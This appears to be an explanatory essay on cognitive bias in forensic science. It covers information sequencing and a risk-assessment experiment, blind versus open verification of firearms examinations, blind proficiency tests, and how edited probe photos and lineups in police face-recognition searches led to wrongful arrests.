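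The ratings are informed guesses. The 5 for a confession rests on one study of novices comparing handwriting and another of polygraph examiners, but the confession story in the 2006 fingerprint experiment changed no decisions. Quigley-McBride and colleagues also don't specify how to combine the three numbers. They suggest that a laboratory might withhold anything rated above some cut-off, but withholding everything with a biasing power of 4 would exclude the suspect's print, which the examiner needs for the comparison.

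Experts can also disagree about what is relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends that a forensic pathologist examine the body before receiving other information. In a letter about LSU-E, Freeman and Strömmer (2021) discuss the autopsy of George Floyd, who died in 2020 while a Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist chose not to watch the video of the restraint before the autopsy. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are the starting point of the investigation, and that nobody should ever hide them from the pathologist. To identify biasing facts, they propose imagining the same events with the identities of the people involved swapped, and checking whether the conclusion changes. By that test, the pathologist should have watched the video but set aside who the two men were.

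### An experiment with criminal risk

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, directly tested the order in which information is released, using assessments in which a psychologist estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Psychologists often use an actuarial scale, which converts a few facts, such as age on release and number of past convictions, into a risk score. These scales generally predict reoffending better than unaided judgment, yet experts regularly override them, almost always to raise the estimated risk.

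The 308 participants were laypeople, most with no experience of assessing risk. They watched a 90-second video about one such scale, read about a fictitious man sentenced to four years in prison for raping a colleague, and answered four of the scale's six questions about him. Everyone then learned that a correct score put his risk below average, with a 12% chance of another violent or sexual offence within five years. Finally, they stated whether their own assessment would match the score or be higher or lower.

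Oberlader and Verschuere randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group received only the facts that the scale required. The second also received, before scoring the man, facts that the scale did not use but that made him look dangerous, such as a lack of empathy for his victim. The third received the same extra facts after scoring him but before giving a final assessment.

| | Irrelevant facts withheld | Irrelevant facts first | Irrelevant facts after scoring |
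|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 106 | 99 | 103 |
| Completed the scale correctly | 81% | 68% | 77% |
| Final assessment departed from the score | 48% | 76% | 72% |
| Average departure (1 = none, 3 = strong) | 1.58 | 1.82 | 1.85 |

The irrelevant facts clearly led people to depart from the score, and almost all who did went higher. Delaying the facts made almost no difference. Slightly fewer people departed from the score when the facts came late, but the average departure was slightly larger.

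The experiment measured how closely people followed an instrument's score. It could not measure how accurately they judged the man, because he was fictional and there was no right answer. Such scales are usually more accurate than the people who override them, so departing from the score is a fair proxy for error on average, but this measure would also count a correctly spotted exception as an error. Almost half of the people who saw no irrelevant information also departed from the score, perhaps because the public tends to overestimate how often sexual offenders reoffend.

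### Reading the Bayes factors

Oberlader and Verschuere report their results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Let H1 be the hypothesis that irrelevant facts increase departures from the score, and H0 the hypothesis that they make no difference. Then

BF10 = P(data | H1) / P(data | H0).

The Bayes factor was 22.76 when data collection stopped, so the results were about 23 times as probable under the hypothesis that the facts biased people as under the hypothesis that they did not. A reader who first thought the two equally likely should now be about 96% confident in the bias. For the delay, H1 was that late release reduces departures. The evidence favoured H0, so the ratio is inverted and written BF01. It was 6.45, so the same reader should be about 87% confident that delay does not help. In the final sample, after exclusions, the two values were 21.53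 and 7.55.

The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, along with a rule to stop collecting data once both Bayes factors passed 5, so they could not keep going until they got the result they wanted. They deviated from the plan by ignoring whether people went above or below the score, but leaving out the few who went below it gave much the same results.

The evidence that delay has no benefit is weaker than the evidence for bias, and a little weaker than the Bayes factor of 6.45 suggests. A Bayes factor depends on how likely each effect size is under H1. The researchers used a standard default, which puts half of the probability under H1 on effects larger than 0.71 standard deviations. The whole bias in this experiment was only about 0.40 standard deviations, and delay can't remove more bias than there is. Much of the probability under H1 was therefore on impossible results,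 which made H0 look better by comparison. Assuming that delay helps, the researchers estimated the benefit at between 0.01 and 0.29. That is good evidence against complete protection, but a modest benefit is still possible.

In groups of about 100, a small true benefit can easily produce nearly identical averages. The similarity of the two averages therefore doesn't settle the concern about sample size, although Oberlader and Verschuere dismiss the concern for that reason.

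### Why the delay did not help

In the two groups that saw the irrelevant facts, 109 of 202 people cited those facts as a reason for going above the score. They seem to have thought that a man without empathy for his victim was more dangerous. Nobody had told them that the facts were irrelevant or how to weigh them.

An examiner who sees a suspect's fingerprint early may start to find its features in a smudge, because the information changes how the examiner perceives the evidence. Delaying the information can prevent this, since the examiner will already have recorded what the smudge looked like. But a delay does not stop people from openly using a fact as a reason, because they can use it whenever it arrives. It may even give the fact more influence. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues cite earlier findings that the evidence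 people see last can carry extra weight.

A second preregistered experiment, *Blind to the Truth?*, separated the two stages more clearly. Its 467 participants scored a victim's statement in a sexual abuse case on four criteria from Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a checklist of features, such as the quantity of detail, that should be more common in true accounts. They then judged the statement's overall credibility. As in the risk experiment, contextual information came before the scoring, after it or not at all.

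Context did not affect the checklist scores, but it strongly biased the final judgment, and sequencing did not protect against this bias. The checklist result is surprising because police officers in an earlier study rated a statement's quality higher when irrelevant information supported the witness. It also limits what the experiment can show about sequencing, because if context did not distort the scores even when it came first, there was no distortion at that stage for a delay to prevent.

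### The dispute over the risk experiment

In 2025, Kukucka, one of the two inventors of LSU-E, and Adele Quigley-McBride, who led the work on the worksheet, published a critical commentary on the risk experiment. They warned that the experiment could give too pessimistic a picture of LSU-E. Oberlader and Verschuere replied the same year in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*.

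The critics' main complaint was that LSU-E would exclude irrelevant information altogether, not release it later. The reply was that forensic psychologists can rarely exclude it, because they usually have little guidance on which parts of a file to consider, and German law requires them to assess the individual case as well as apply a scale. The experiment did not test LSU-E as its inventors describe it, so it can't show that LSU-E fails. But it did test what is likely to happen wherever an expert has to read the whole file, and in that situation the ordering offered little or no protection. The results also support the critics' advice to exclude irrelevant information, because the group that never saw it stayed closest to the score.

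Kukucka and Quigley-McBride also objected that participants learned the correct score before making their final assessment, which would not happen in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere accept that this made the experiment less realistic, but explain that they wanted everyone to start from the same baseline. The objection seems more serious than they allow. Delaying irrelevant facts is partly meant to keep them from distorting the score. Giving everyone the correct score removed any such distortion before the final assessment, so sequencing could not help in one of the main ways it otherwise might have.

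The results weakly suggest that the distortion was real. Of the people who read the irrelevant facts before scoring, 32% made a mistake on the scale, compared with 21% of everyone else. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in thirty. But Oberlader and Verschuere did not set out to test this difference, and a longer text might cause more slips without biasing anyone, so the gap is mainly a reason to run another experiment.

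Finally, the critics noted that the design could not show how people's assessments changed as new information came in, and the researchers agreed. Participants in the delayed group completed the scale but did not record their own view of the man's risk before reading the damning facts. They therefore had no earlier opinion to defend or revise, and no limit on how much they could change their assessment. Neither experiment tested the limits on later changes, which distinguish LSU from the 2008 procedure.

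### Evidence from working laboratories

The risk experiment used laypeople. Oberlader and Verschuere expect experts to behave the same way, but they call for a replication with experts. Practitioners may be less willing to assume this. Pena, in *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience, and Stimulus Material*, attributes practitioners' resistance to bias-reduction measures partly to earlier researchers' use of untrained undergraduates, which Ostrum also complained about.

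Most of what laboratories have published is about how to introduce the procedure. Quigley-McBride and colleagues noted in 2022 that a growing number of laboratories used LSU but few had described how. They could cite first-hand accounts from only three fields: insect evidence, firearms and bloodstains. Their paper includes no trial of the worksheet. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary for laboratories by CSAFE, a research centre at Iowa State University, nevertheless describes LSU-E as "still effective when used at any point in the analyst's workflow".

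Costa Rica's national forensic science department ran a pilot in the section that examines questioned documents, such as disputed handwriting, and published an article about it in December 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice, whose training programme supported the work, reports in *Costa Rica* (2025) that the section combined LSU with staff training and blind proficiency tests (test cases seeded among the real ones). Such tests could supply the kind of data Wells had asked for in DNA work. The Department describes the pilot as a foundation for extending the measures, but gives no error rates and no comparison with earlier casework. Because the section combined three measures, a fall in errors would not show how much LSU contributed.

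Forensic Science SA, an Australian laboratory, assessed the risk of bias across its disciplines and how well its existing safeguards worked. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* presents the benefit of adding more measures as limited. This conclusion rests on the laboratory's judgment of its own risk rather than a measurement of its errors, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who wants a busy laboratory to adopt a worksheet that nobody has tested in casework.

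### The first judgment and the final one

Releasing information in a fixed order ensures that an expert's first recorded judgment is unaffected by anything the expert has not yet seen. An examiner who has never seen the suspect's print, for example, cannot have copied features from it. This follows from the procedure itself and needs no experiment, provided nobody leaks the information. The first judgment could also keep later information from distorting the final one, but that depends on how people behave, and it did not happen in either experiment.

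How much this matters depends on which judgment people use. If a fingerprint examiner's first report goes to the court as written, the court has independent evidence even if the examiner later changes their mind. A forensic psychologist, however, has to give a single overall opinion that takes the delayed facts into account. When a doctor reads a scan before and after seeing an AI system's answer, someone likewise has to decide which reading to use.

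When the final judgment is the one that counts, it needs its own protection. The risk experiment supports only one measure, which is withholding the irrelevant facts. For cases where the expert has to see them, Oberlader and Verschuere suggest standards for when to depart from a score and by how much. Their participants had no such standards. LSU's limits on later changes would similarly restrict how far examiners could revise fingerprint judgments. Both ideas are plausible but still need testing.

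Keeping the first judgment on file also lets anyone who sees both judgments check how much the expert's opinion changed and ask why. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to experts who had followed procedures for managing context. That added weight makes sense if the expert reports a judgment recorded before seeing the biasing information. But if jurors hear only an opinion that the expert formed after reading the whole file, they may trust it more because of a procedure that did not protect it.

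## Blind second examination of bullets and cartridge cases

Another way to protect a final judgment is to have a second examiner verify it. In many forensic laboratories, however, the verifier already knows the first examiner's conclusion, as the FBI's verifier did in the Mayfield case.

Some of the best evidence on whether that matters comes from firearms examiners, who compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases (the metal shells that hold the powder). They usually report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns), or an inconclusive result. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) know of only one study of how verification affects these conclusions.

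### Open and blind review of real cases

Erwin Mattijssen of the Netherlands Forensic Institute and colleagues published that study in 2020. Using real European casework, they compared open review, in which the second examiner saw the first examiner's interpretation and proposed conclusion, with blind review, in which the second examiner saw neither. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, examiners disagreed on 42.3% of the proposed conclusions under blind review and 12.5% under open review. The odds of disagreement were about five times as high under blind review (42.3/57.7 against 12.5/87.5).

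The examiners disagreed about how strong the evidence was, so they could disagree without one saying "same gun" and the other "different guns". Such contradictions seem to be rare. *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (Bullet Black Box Working Group, 2025), by a panel of firearms experts, reviews an American study of 49 examiners. In that study, two examiners contradicted each other about the same bullets less than 1% of the time. Almost all their other disagreements were about whether the marks were good enough to support a conclusion.

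The odds that a proposed conclusion became the final one were also about 2.5 times higher if it came from a higher-status examiner. Mattijssen, Kerkhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Interpol review of forensic firearm examination 2019–2022*, explain that "reporting" examiners had more influence on the outcome of discussions than others. Scurich and Albright treat the effect of status as clear evidence of bias, but it could partly reflect skill if the examiners a laboratory allows to testify are right more often. Blind review does not remove this influence, because the two examiners must still settle their differences afterwards. The working group recommends that verifiers document their findings before any discussion, which at least preserves the junior examiner's view.

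Because these were real cases, nobody knew for certain which gun had fired what, so the researchers could not count errors. More disagreement under blind review does not prove that there were fewer errors, since two examiners guessing at random would often disagree and often be wrong. A blind verifier may disagree because either examiner made a mistake or because they differ on how much similarity is enough. An open verifier may agree because the first examiner's notes describe a real feature that the verifier would have missed. The study is good evidence that seeing the first answer changes the second. If the two sets of cases were equally difficult, open review led to about 70% fewer disagreements than blind review would have.

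### Copied errors and shared errors

Suppose a laboratory compares 10,000 pairs of items from different guns, and each examiner makes a false identification in 2% of comparisons. One examiner working alone makes 200 false identifications. An independent verifier repeats 2% of those, which leaves 4. If the verifier instead adopts the first answer 80% of the time and judges independently otherwise, copying preserves 160 of the errors and the verifier independently repeats about one more, which leaves 161. The 80% is an assumption, but the 2020 study suggests it is not absurd. If copying explained the whole drop in disagreement under open review, the copying rate would be about 70%, which would leave 141 errors.

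The figure of 4 assumes that every comparison is equally difficult. Suppose instead that all the errors fall on the hardest tenth of the items, where each examiner is wrong 20% of the time. The first examiner still makes 200 errors in total, but a blind verifier now repeats 20% of them, which leaves 40. In general, if p is the chance of a false identification on a given item, and both examiners find the same items difficult, the expected number of shared errors among N comparisons is

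N × (mean of p² over all items) = N × [(mean of p)² + variance of p].

The variance is zero only if all items are equally difficult. Any unevenness adds shared errors that blinding can't remove.

Errors can also be concentrated in a few examiners, which makes them much easier to catch through blind verification. If one examiner in ten makes all the errors, any colleague who repeats the examination blind will catch them.

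| Where the errors fall | One examiner alone | Verifier copies 80% of answers | Blind verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across items and examiners | 200 | 161 | 4 |
| On the hardest tenth of items | 200 | 168 | 40 |
| On one examiner in ten | 200 | 160 | 0 |

A few examiners seem to make a disproportionate share of false identifications. In the Bullet Black Box Study, two of the 49 participants made more than half of them. No second examiner repeated any of these errors, which is encouraging, but usually no more than three people examined each set of bullets, so there were few opportunities for a repeat. Monson, Smith and Peters (2023), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, found overall false-positive rates of under 1%, but one participant made false identifications in 4 of 18 comparisons of bullets from different guns.

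Wrong exclusions depend more on the items. In the Bullet Black Box Study, almost all of them occurred when the same gun had fired two different types of ammunition. Ulery and colleagues found a similar pattern among fingerprint examiners. No two examiners made the same false match, but a blind second examiner would have repeated about 19% of the wrong exclusions. If those errors had been independent, the figure would have been close to the overall error rate of 7.5%.

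False identifications can be concentrated in difficult items too. In 2023, the company Collaborative Testing Services sent about 280 examiners a test that included three bullets from one gun and samples from another gun of the same general type. Scurich and Albright calculate that 19.2% of the answers about those three bullets were false identifications. A blind verifier with the same bullets would have had roughly a one in five chance of repeating a false identification, similar to the example of the hardest tenth. The comparison is rough because the marks varied between test sets. One laboratory that bought two sets judged that only one supported definite conclusions.

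Some of the examiners who made these errors had assumed that at least one bullet had to match. Two examiners can share that assumption without seeing each other's answers. In casework, a request to "match these bullets to this gun" could mislead both. A laboratory that hides the first examiner's conclusion from the verifier therefore still needs to withhold irrelevant information about the case.

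### Is open verification worse than none?

One examiner who made a false identification in the 2023 test reported that a colleague had verified it "independently, but not blinded" and had agreed without discussion. Something similar happened in casework at Rhode Island's crime laboratory, where three examiners matched cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun. One case had marks with rounded corners, and the other had marks with square corners. Scientific American attributes the mistake partly to a search for confirming details and says that non-blind verification compounded it.

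Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" to the extent that it gives the impression of independent agreement. A simple calculation supports this, assuming that errors are spread evenly and that examiners nearly always recognise a true match. With a 2% false-positive rate, one examiner's identification has a likelihood ratio of about 50, and two independent identifications together have a ratio of 2,500. If the verifier copies the first examiner's conclusion 80% of the time, the combined ratio is only about 62. A juror who takes the two signatures for independent opinions therefore overestimates the strength of the evidence by a factor of about 40. The same mistake is possible under the EU rule that two people must separately verify certain face-recognition matches, if the second person knows what the first decided.

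In the same example, however, open verification catches 39 of the 200 errors. It is worse than no verification only if people trust the second signature too much, or if the first examiner takes less care because a colleague will check the work. A laboratory could prevent much of that excess trust by stating in its report that the verifier knew the original conclusion. Even so, a blind verifier would catch 196 of the 200 errors.

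Laboratories have practical reasons for using open review. A second full examination takes a lot of time. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, a 2022 survey of 79 examiners, the most common answer was that a bullet examination takes two to four hours. An open verifier can go straight to the marks that a colleague has photographed, whereas a blind verifier has to find them again. In a small laboratory, everyone qualified may also have already heard about the case. The working group suggests that such laboratories arrange verification with neighbouring agencies.

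Open review also catches clerical mistakes. Mattijssen and colleagues describe a test in which 74 examiners compared bullets from 30 consecutively made Beretta barrels. The false-positive rate was 0.55%, but it fell to 0.08% once the researchers corrected typing errors. Whoever checks the report against the notes has to see both, but doesn't have to be the verifier. The working group recommends that, where possible, one examiner repeat the comparison blind and another review the finished file.

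Scurich and Albright see no legitimate reason for non-blind verification. That seems too strong for a laboratory that can't staff a second full examination, but cost justifies limiting blind verification, not abandoning it. In the Bullet Black Box Study, 12% of examiners worked for agencies that always required blind verification and 27% for agencies that always required non-blind verification. The remaining 61% said their agencies verified only some decisions. The working group, most of whose members are firearms examiners, unanimously recommended verifying every conclusion, with at least some of the checks blind. Verifying only identifications would leave wrong exclusions unchecked and let a blind verifier guess the first result.

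The group also recommended that examiners not choose their own verifiers, and that laboratories rotate or randomise assignments where practical. A few examiners make most of the false identifications, and if two of them regularly verified each other, even blind checks would miss more errors.

### Known-answer items in real casework

Blind proficiency tests show whether a laboratory's conclusions are correct, which a field study of real cases does not. Examiners know that tests may arrive among their real cases, but not which cases are tests.

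The Dutch National Police ran a programme of such tests at the Netherlands Forensic Institute in 2015 and 2016. Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues (2018) report in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* that a police officer used 40 pistols to produce 137 cartridge cases and divided them into 21 tests. To imitate real evidence, the police corroded some of the cartridges with salt water and drove a vehicle over some of the fired cases. They disguised eight tests as criminal cases from Caribbean islands. Because St. Maarten pays for the institute's services, they prepared a mock signed invoice for the tests supposedly from there.

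The examiners reached 53 conclusions, all of them correct. Of these, 31 concerned cartridge cases from the same gun and 22 concerned cartridge cases from different guns. With so few conclusions, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from zero to 6.8%. Examiners also recognised three of the tests, partly because they contained cartridge cases from several guns of the same type. Such mixtures are unusual in casework, but without them examiners would have no chance to make a false identification. Excluding those three tests leaves 39 conclusions and raises the upper limit to about 9%. The programme covered only brief examinations in minor cases, so it provides little evidence about the more thorough work that goes to court.

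The Houston Forensic Science Center has run a longer programme. Its quality staff fire guns, including some that the police are about to destroy, and mark many of the bullets and cartridge cases with ultraviolet ink so that they can later check which gun each came from. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 test cases between December 2015 and June 2021, with 570 determinations. None was a false identification or a false elimination. But excluding 12 comparisons with no known answer, 40.3% of the results were inconclusive even though the items had a definite source. The share was 31% for items from the same gun and 74% for items from different guns.

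Houston does not count these inconclusive results as errors, and its staff had deliberately included difficult items. Still, an examiner who reports "inconclusive" cannot make a false identification. Only 143 of the comparisons involved different guns, so although there were no false identifications, the true rate could still be about 2%, or somewhat more because many comparisons came from the same case.

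Neither programme can show how much verification contributed, because at least two examiners took part in each Dutch test and two agreed on each Houston result. In Houston, the second examiner normally sees the first one's conclusion, and managers select only about one case a month for blind verification. After the laboratory introduced a policy for handling disagreements in 2018, its staff documented only one test case in which two examiners reached different conclusions. The first examiner called a comparison of two distorted bullets inconclusive, while the second concluded that the same gun had fired both. After discussion they settled on "inconclusive", although the second examiner was right. The manager judged the cautious answer appropriate, but the example shows that two people can resolve a disagreement by dropping the correct answer.

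Keeping the tests secret is hard. Peter Stout, who heads the Houston laboratory, offered a gift card to examiners who spotted a test and charged them a dollar for a false alarm. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), a follow-up paper by Nicholas Scurich, Stout and colleagues, compared the tests that examiners had recognised with those they had not. Examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew they were being tested.

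If awareness caused that difference, error rates from announced tests may be too low, because examiners avoid risky answers when they know they are being tested. The evidence is thin, because only three of 11 examiners recognised tests and the journal has opened an investigation after complaints about the paper. The recognised tests may also have been harder. In the Dutch programme, examiners recognised tests by their unusual mixture of similar guns, and similar guns make a definite conclusion harder to reach.

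Known-answer items could also settle what the 2020 study left open. A laboratory could send the same items through open and blind verification and count the errors that remain after each, but false identifications are so rare that this might take thousands of tests. It would be quicker to attach a wrong first conclusion to known-answer items and measure directly how often verifiers go along with it. The laboratory could stop the false results before they reached a real case.

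## Altered photographs in police face searches

The operator of a police face search may edit or replace the photograph from the crime scene before running the search, so the reviewer may not see the original. A firearms examiner who verifies a colleague's work blind, by contrast, still looks at the bullets from the crime scene.

In April 2017 a security camera in a New York pharmacy recorded a man who appeared to be stealing beer. The still was pixelated and showed only part of his face, and the police department's face-recognition system returned no useful matches. A detective in the face-recognition unit thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson. Detectives searched with clear photographs of Harrelson from the internet instead and picked someone from the candidate list as a match, which led to an arrest. The person arrested may have been the thief, but the search provided little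 evidence of that. Clare Garvie made the case public in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), a report from the Georgetown Center on Privacy and Technology.

### What operators add to a photograph

Garvie drew on police presentations and on records that her centre obtained from departments across the United States. The same New York unit had used a photograph of a New York Knicks basketball player to look for a man wanted for assault. More often it edited the suspect's own photograph, and some of the edits added parts of a face that the camera had not recorded:

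| Practice | What the operator or software supplied |
|---|---|
| Searching with a celebrity lookalike | The whole face |
| Pasting in open eyes or a closed mouth | Another person's eyes or mouth, found online |
| Merging photographs of two people who look alike | Features of the second person |
| Mirroring half a face | The hidden half, copied from the visible half |
| Cloning parts of the image | In one case, the left cheek and the entire chin |
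| Turning the head to the front with 3D software | The hidden parts, estimated partly from an average face |

An operator who crops a photograph or corrects its brightness works only with what the camera recorded. Even these edits can be biased, but unlike pasting in another person's mouth, they don't add someone else's features to the suspect's face.

At least half a dozen departments allowed or encouraged searches with sketches based on a witness's description. Garvie cites a 2013 test in which Scott Klum and colleagues ran sketches through a commercial system against 10,000 photographs. The right person was among the top 200 candidates for 4.1% of one kind of sketch and 6.7% of another. A random list of 200 would include that person 2% of the time, so the searches did only two or three times better than chance. The New York unit had tried sketches and decided they did not work. The sheriff's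 office in Pinellas County, Florida, also doubted they would work but still permitted them.

The New York police responded that they used the technology responsibly and only to produce leads, according to CBS News' *NYPD Used Woody Harrelson Photo To Find Lookalike Beer Thief*. Sergeant Jessica McRorie said that the department had never arrested anyone on a face match alone and that officers always needed to investigate further. She also said that the department was reviewing its procedures. She described what officers do after a search but did not defend the choice of photograph. The further investigation could be slight. In one case that Garvie describes, officers texted a witness a single photograph, asked whether this was the guy, and made an arrest when the witness said yes.

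Between October 2011 and April 2017, the department counted 3,817 possible matches, 2,878 arrests and five misidentifications. The five include only the mistakes it discovered, and an arrest doesn't confirm that the match was right. The figures also don't separate edited photographs from untouched ones, so nobody can tell from them how often an edit led to the wrong person.

### What the score measures

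A face-recognition system converts each photograph into a template, a set of numbers describing the face, and scores how similar two templates are. It does not distinguish between what the camera captured in the probe photograph and what the operator added. Garvie points out that if only 60% of the face in an edited photograph belongs to the suspect, the system could still report a match with 95% confidence. That figure would describe how closely the candidate resembles the edited picture.

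In the Harrelson search, none of the probe came from the suspect. Let d(x, y) be the distance between the templates of two faces, which is smaller the more alike they are. The detectives wanted to know d(thief, candidate), but the system measured d(Harrelson, candidate). If d behaves like an ordinary distance, the most they could infer is

|d(thief, Harrelson) − d(Harrelson, candidate)| ≤ d(thief, candidate) ≤ d(thief, Harrelson) + d(Harrelson, candidate).

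Suppose a system treats two faces less than 1.0 apart as a likely match. The candidate is 0.8 from Harrelson, and the thief, who is a different person from Harrelson, is 1.2 from him. The thief and the candidate could then be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.0 apart, which covers both a close match and no resemblance. The detectives did not know the distance between the thief and Harrelson. They had only one detective's impression that the two looked alike, based on a still that was too poor for the system to use.

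A pasted mouth causes a smaller version of the same problem. Candidates whose mouths resemble the donor's may move up the list, even though nobody knows what the suspect's closed mouth looked like. An operator who already suspects someone may also unintentionally choose a donor who resembles that person.

Operators often edit a photograph because the first search failed, and they can keep editing until a plausible face appears. Suppose the offender is not in the database, and each version of the photograph has a 10% chance of returning a convincing lookalike. With five versions, the chance of at least one lookalike rises to 41% if the searches are independent. Searches using versions of the same photograph are not independent, so the real increase would be smaller. A reviewer who sees only the last candidate list doesn't know about the earlier attempts.

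That reviewer may also count the added features as evidence. If the candidate's mouth resembles the pasted one, the edited photograph looks more like the candidate than the original does. The FBI examiner in the Mayfield case read features of the suspect's fingerprint into a blurred print, but his colleagues could still look at the same print. Garvie writes that it would be a scandal if a fingerprint examiner drew in missing ridges. Reviewers could spot a pasted mouth if they were shown the original photograph, but a sketch has no original photograph to show them.

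### From a phone picture to an arrest in Florida

A face search can also lead to a wrongful arrest when nobody has retouched the photograph. Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing officers and agencies over his arrest, with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) among his lawyers. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account, but Dillon has yet to prove its allegations.

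In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day a police officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The pictures were low-resolution, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The ACLU believes that the police searched with these pictures rather than a copy of the video. If so, they used a worse version of an already poor image, but Dillon's lawyers do not allege that anyone edited the face.

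James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, submitted the pictures to a face-recognition system. On 15 December he emailed the result to Scott O'Connell, the officer investigating the case, who recorded it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. A similarity score of 93% does not mean there is a 93% chance that two photographs show the same person. It also means little without the other candidates' scores, since 93 stands out if the next highest score is 60 but not if it is 92. Walters allegedly sent no other scores and no warning about the quality of the pictures.

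O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls him saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. If Dillon's account is right, O'Connell was already treating the question as settled, although he had several ways to test the lead.

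O'Connell's notes already contained the best evidence against the match. The restaurant's manager had told him that the man was a regular customer, which is unlikely for someone who lives 300 miles away. In January a search of number-plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the day before or after. This is weaker evidence, since a driver can miss the readers or borrow a car. O'Connell allegedly never compared the scar with the footage, and his warrant application did not mention the phone call, the plate search or that the man was a regular.

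The application relied on the face match and a photo lineup. Another officer had shown six photographs to the manager, who wrote that she was 100% sure Dillon was the man she had seen that night. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. Police arrested Dillon later that month, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

The Jacksonville Beach police have said only that prosecutors decide whether to proceed with a warrant. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff, said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face-recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Yet the ACLU alleges that his agency relied on an "85% match" and a lineup in the case of Jalil Richardson. Richardson was at work in Charlotte, 400 miles away, at the time of a car theft in Jacksonville. He spent nearly three months in jail in 2026.

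### The fake ID in Fargo

Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent about six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, where she says she had never been. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), which summarises her lawsuit, the suspect had used a fake ID at several banks around Fargo. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from that ID through facial recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media as a potential lead.

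There is no sign that the police altered the photograph. But a forger can put anyone's face on a fake ID, so the person who matches the photograph may not be the person who used the card. As in the Harrelson search, the match is useful only if the face in the probe resembles the offender's. The police could check this because cameras had filmed the suspect at the banks. Lipps says the woman in the footage had a different build, different facial features and different tattoos.

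Lipps alleges that Lucas Heck, the Fargo detective who requested the arrest warrant, did so without a thorough investigation or enough evidence. If so, he treated another department's lead as an identification. He is not accused of running the search himself. Police arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she left jail on Christmas Eve after her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The face match may not account for all six months in jail, because part of her detention in Tennessee overlapped with proceedings over alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter.

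The Fargo police at first denied any wrongdoing, but in March 2026 then-chief Dave Zibolski admitted errors in the investigation (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September. The city has since asked a federal judge to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

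### Why a lineup repeats the search's mistake

The face search returned Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and the manager was also looking for someone who resembled that man. The manager's certainty was therefore not the independent support for the face match that it appeared to be. An innocent person returned by a face search is likely to look like the culprit, so a witness may misidentify them too.

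The fillers in the lineup make this worse, because police usually choose them to look like the suspect. When the suspect is an innocent lookalike found by a face search, these fillers tend to resemble the real offender less than the suspect does, which makes the suspect the best match in the lineup.

Suppose a witness picks the real offender from a six-person lineup 60% of the time (the numbers here are invented). If detectives found an innocent suspect without a face search, and all six people look about equally like the offender, the witness might pick that suspect 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If a face search instead produced an innocent suspect who closely resembles the offender, the witness might pick them 50% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.2. The lineup then adds almost no evidence beyond the search result, however confident the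 witness is.

Blinding does not solve this problem, because the resemblance is in the photographs themselves. It is still worthwhile, since an officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect can't hint at the answer, and a witness who hasn't heard about the face match can't defer to it. The fillers could come from the same candidate list as the suspect, so that all of them resemble the probe. In the fingerprint experiments with fillers from a search system, this kind of lineup protected innocent suspects but also prevented many correct matches, and it might do the same with faces.

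By the ACLU's count, witnesses picked the wrongly matched person from a photo lineup in more than half of the 15 known US cases in which a false face match led to a wrongful arrest. The lineups in those cases failed to stop the false match from leading to an arrest. The figure is not an error rate for lineups, because it leaves out cases in which a witness rejected a false match and cases in which the match was right.

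In 2019, the Georgetown Center on Privacy and Technology recommended that police always show witnesses a photo array after a face match, and also find a concrete link between the suspect and the crime, such as a shared address. The later cases suggest that the link matters far more than the array. An officer can treat the array as the main check because it gives a clear answer, whereas looking for a link can take weeks and turn up nothing.

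In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a false face-recognition match to footage from a boutique (Jones, 2026, *The Face of Criminality*). Here too, police had used a photo lineup after the search. Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face-recognition result followed by a photo lineup, and the ACLU lists Indiana as having the same restriction. Under this rule, the search and the lineup in effect count as one piece of evidence, and police need other evidence to make an arrest.

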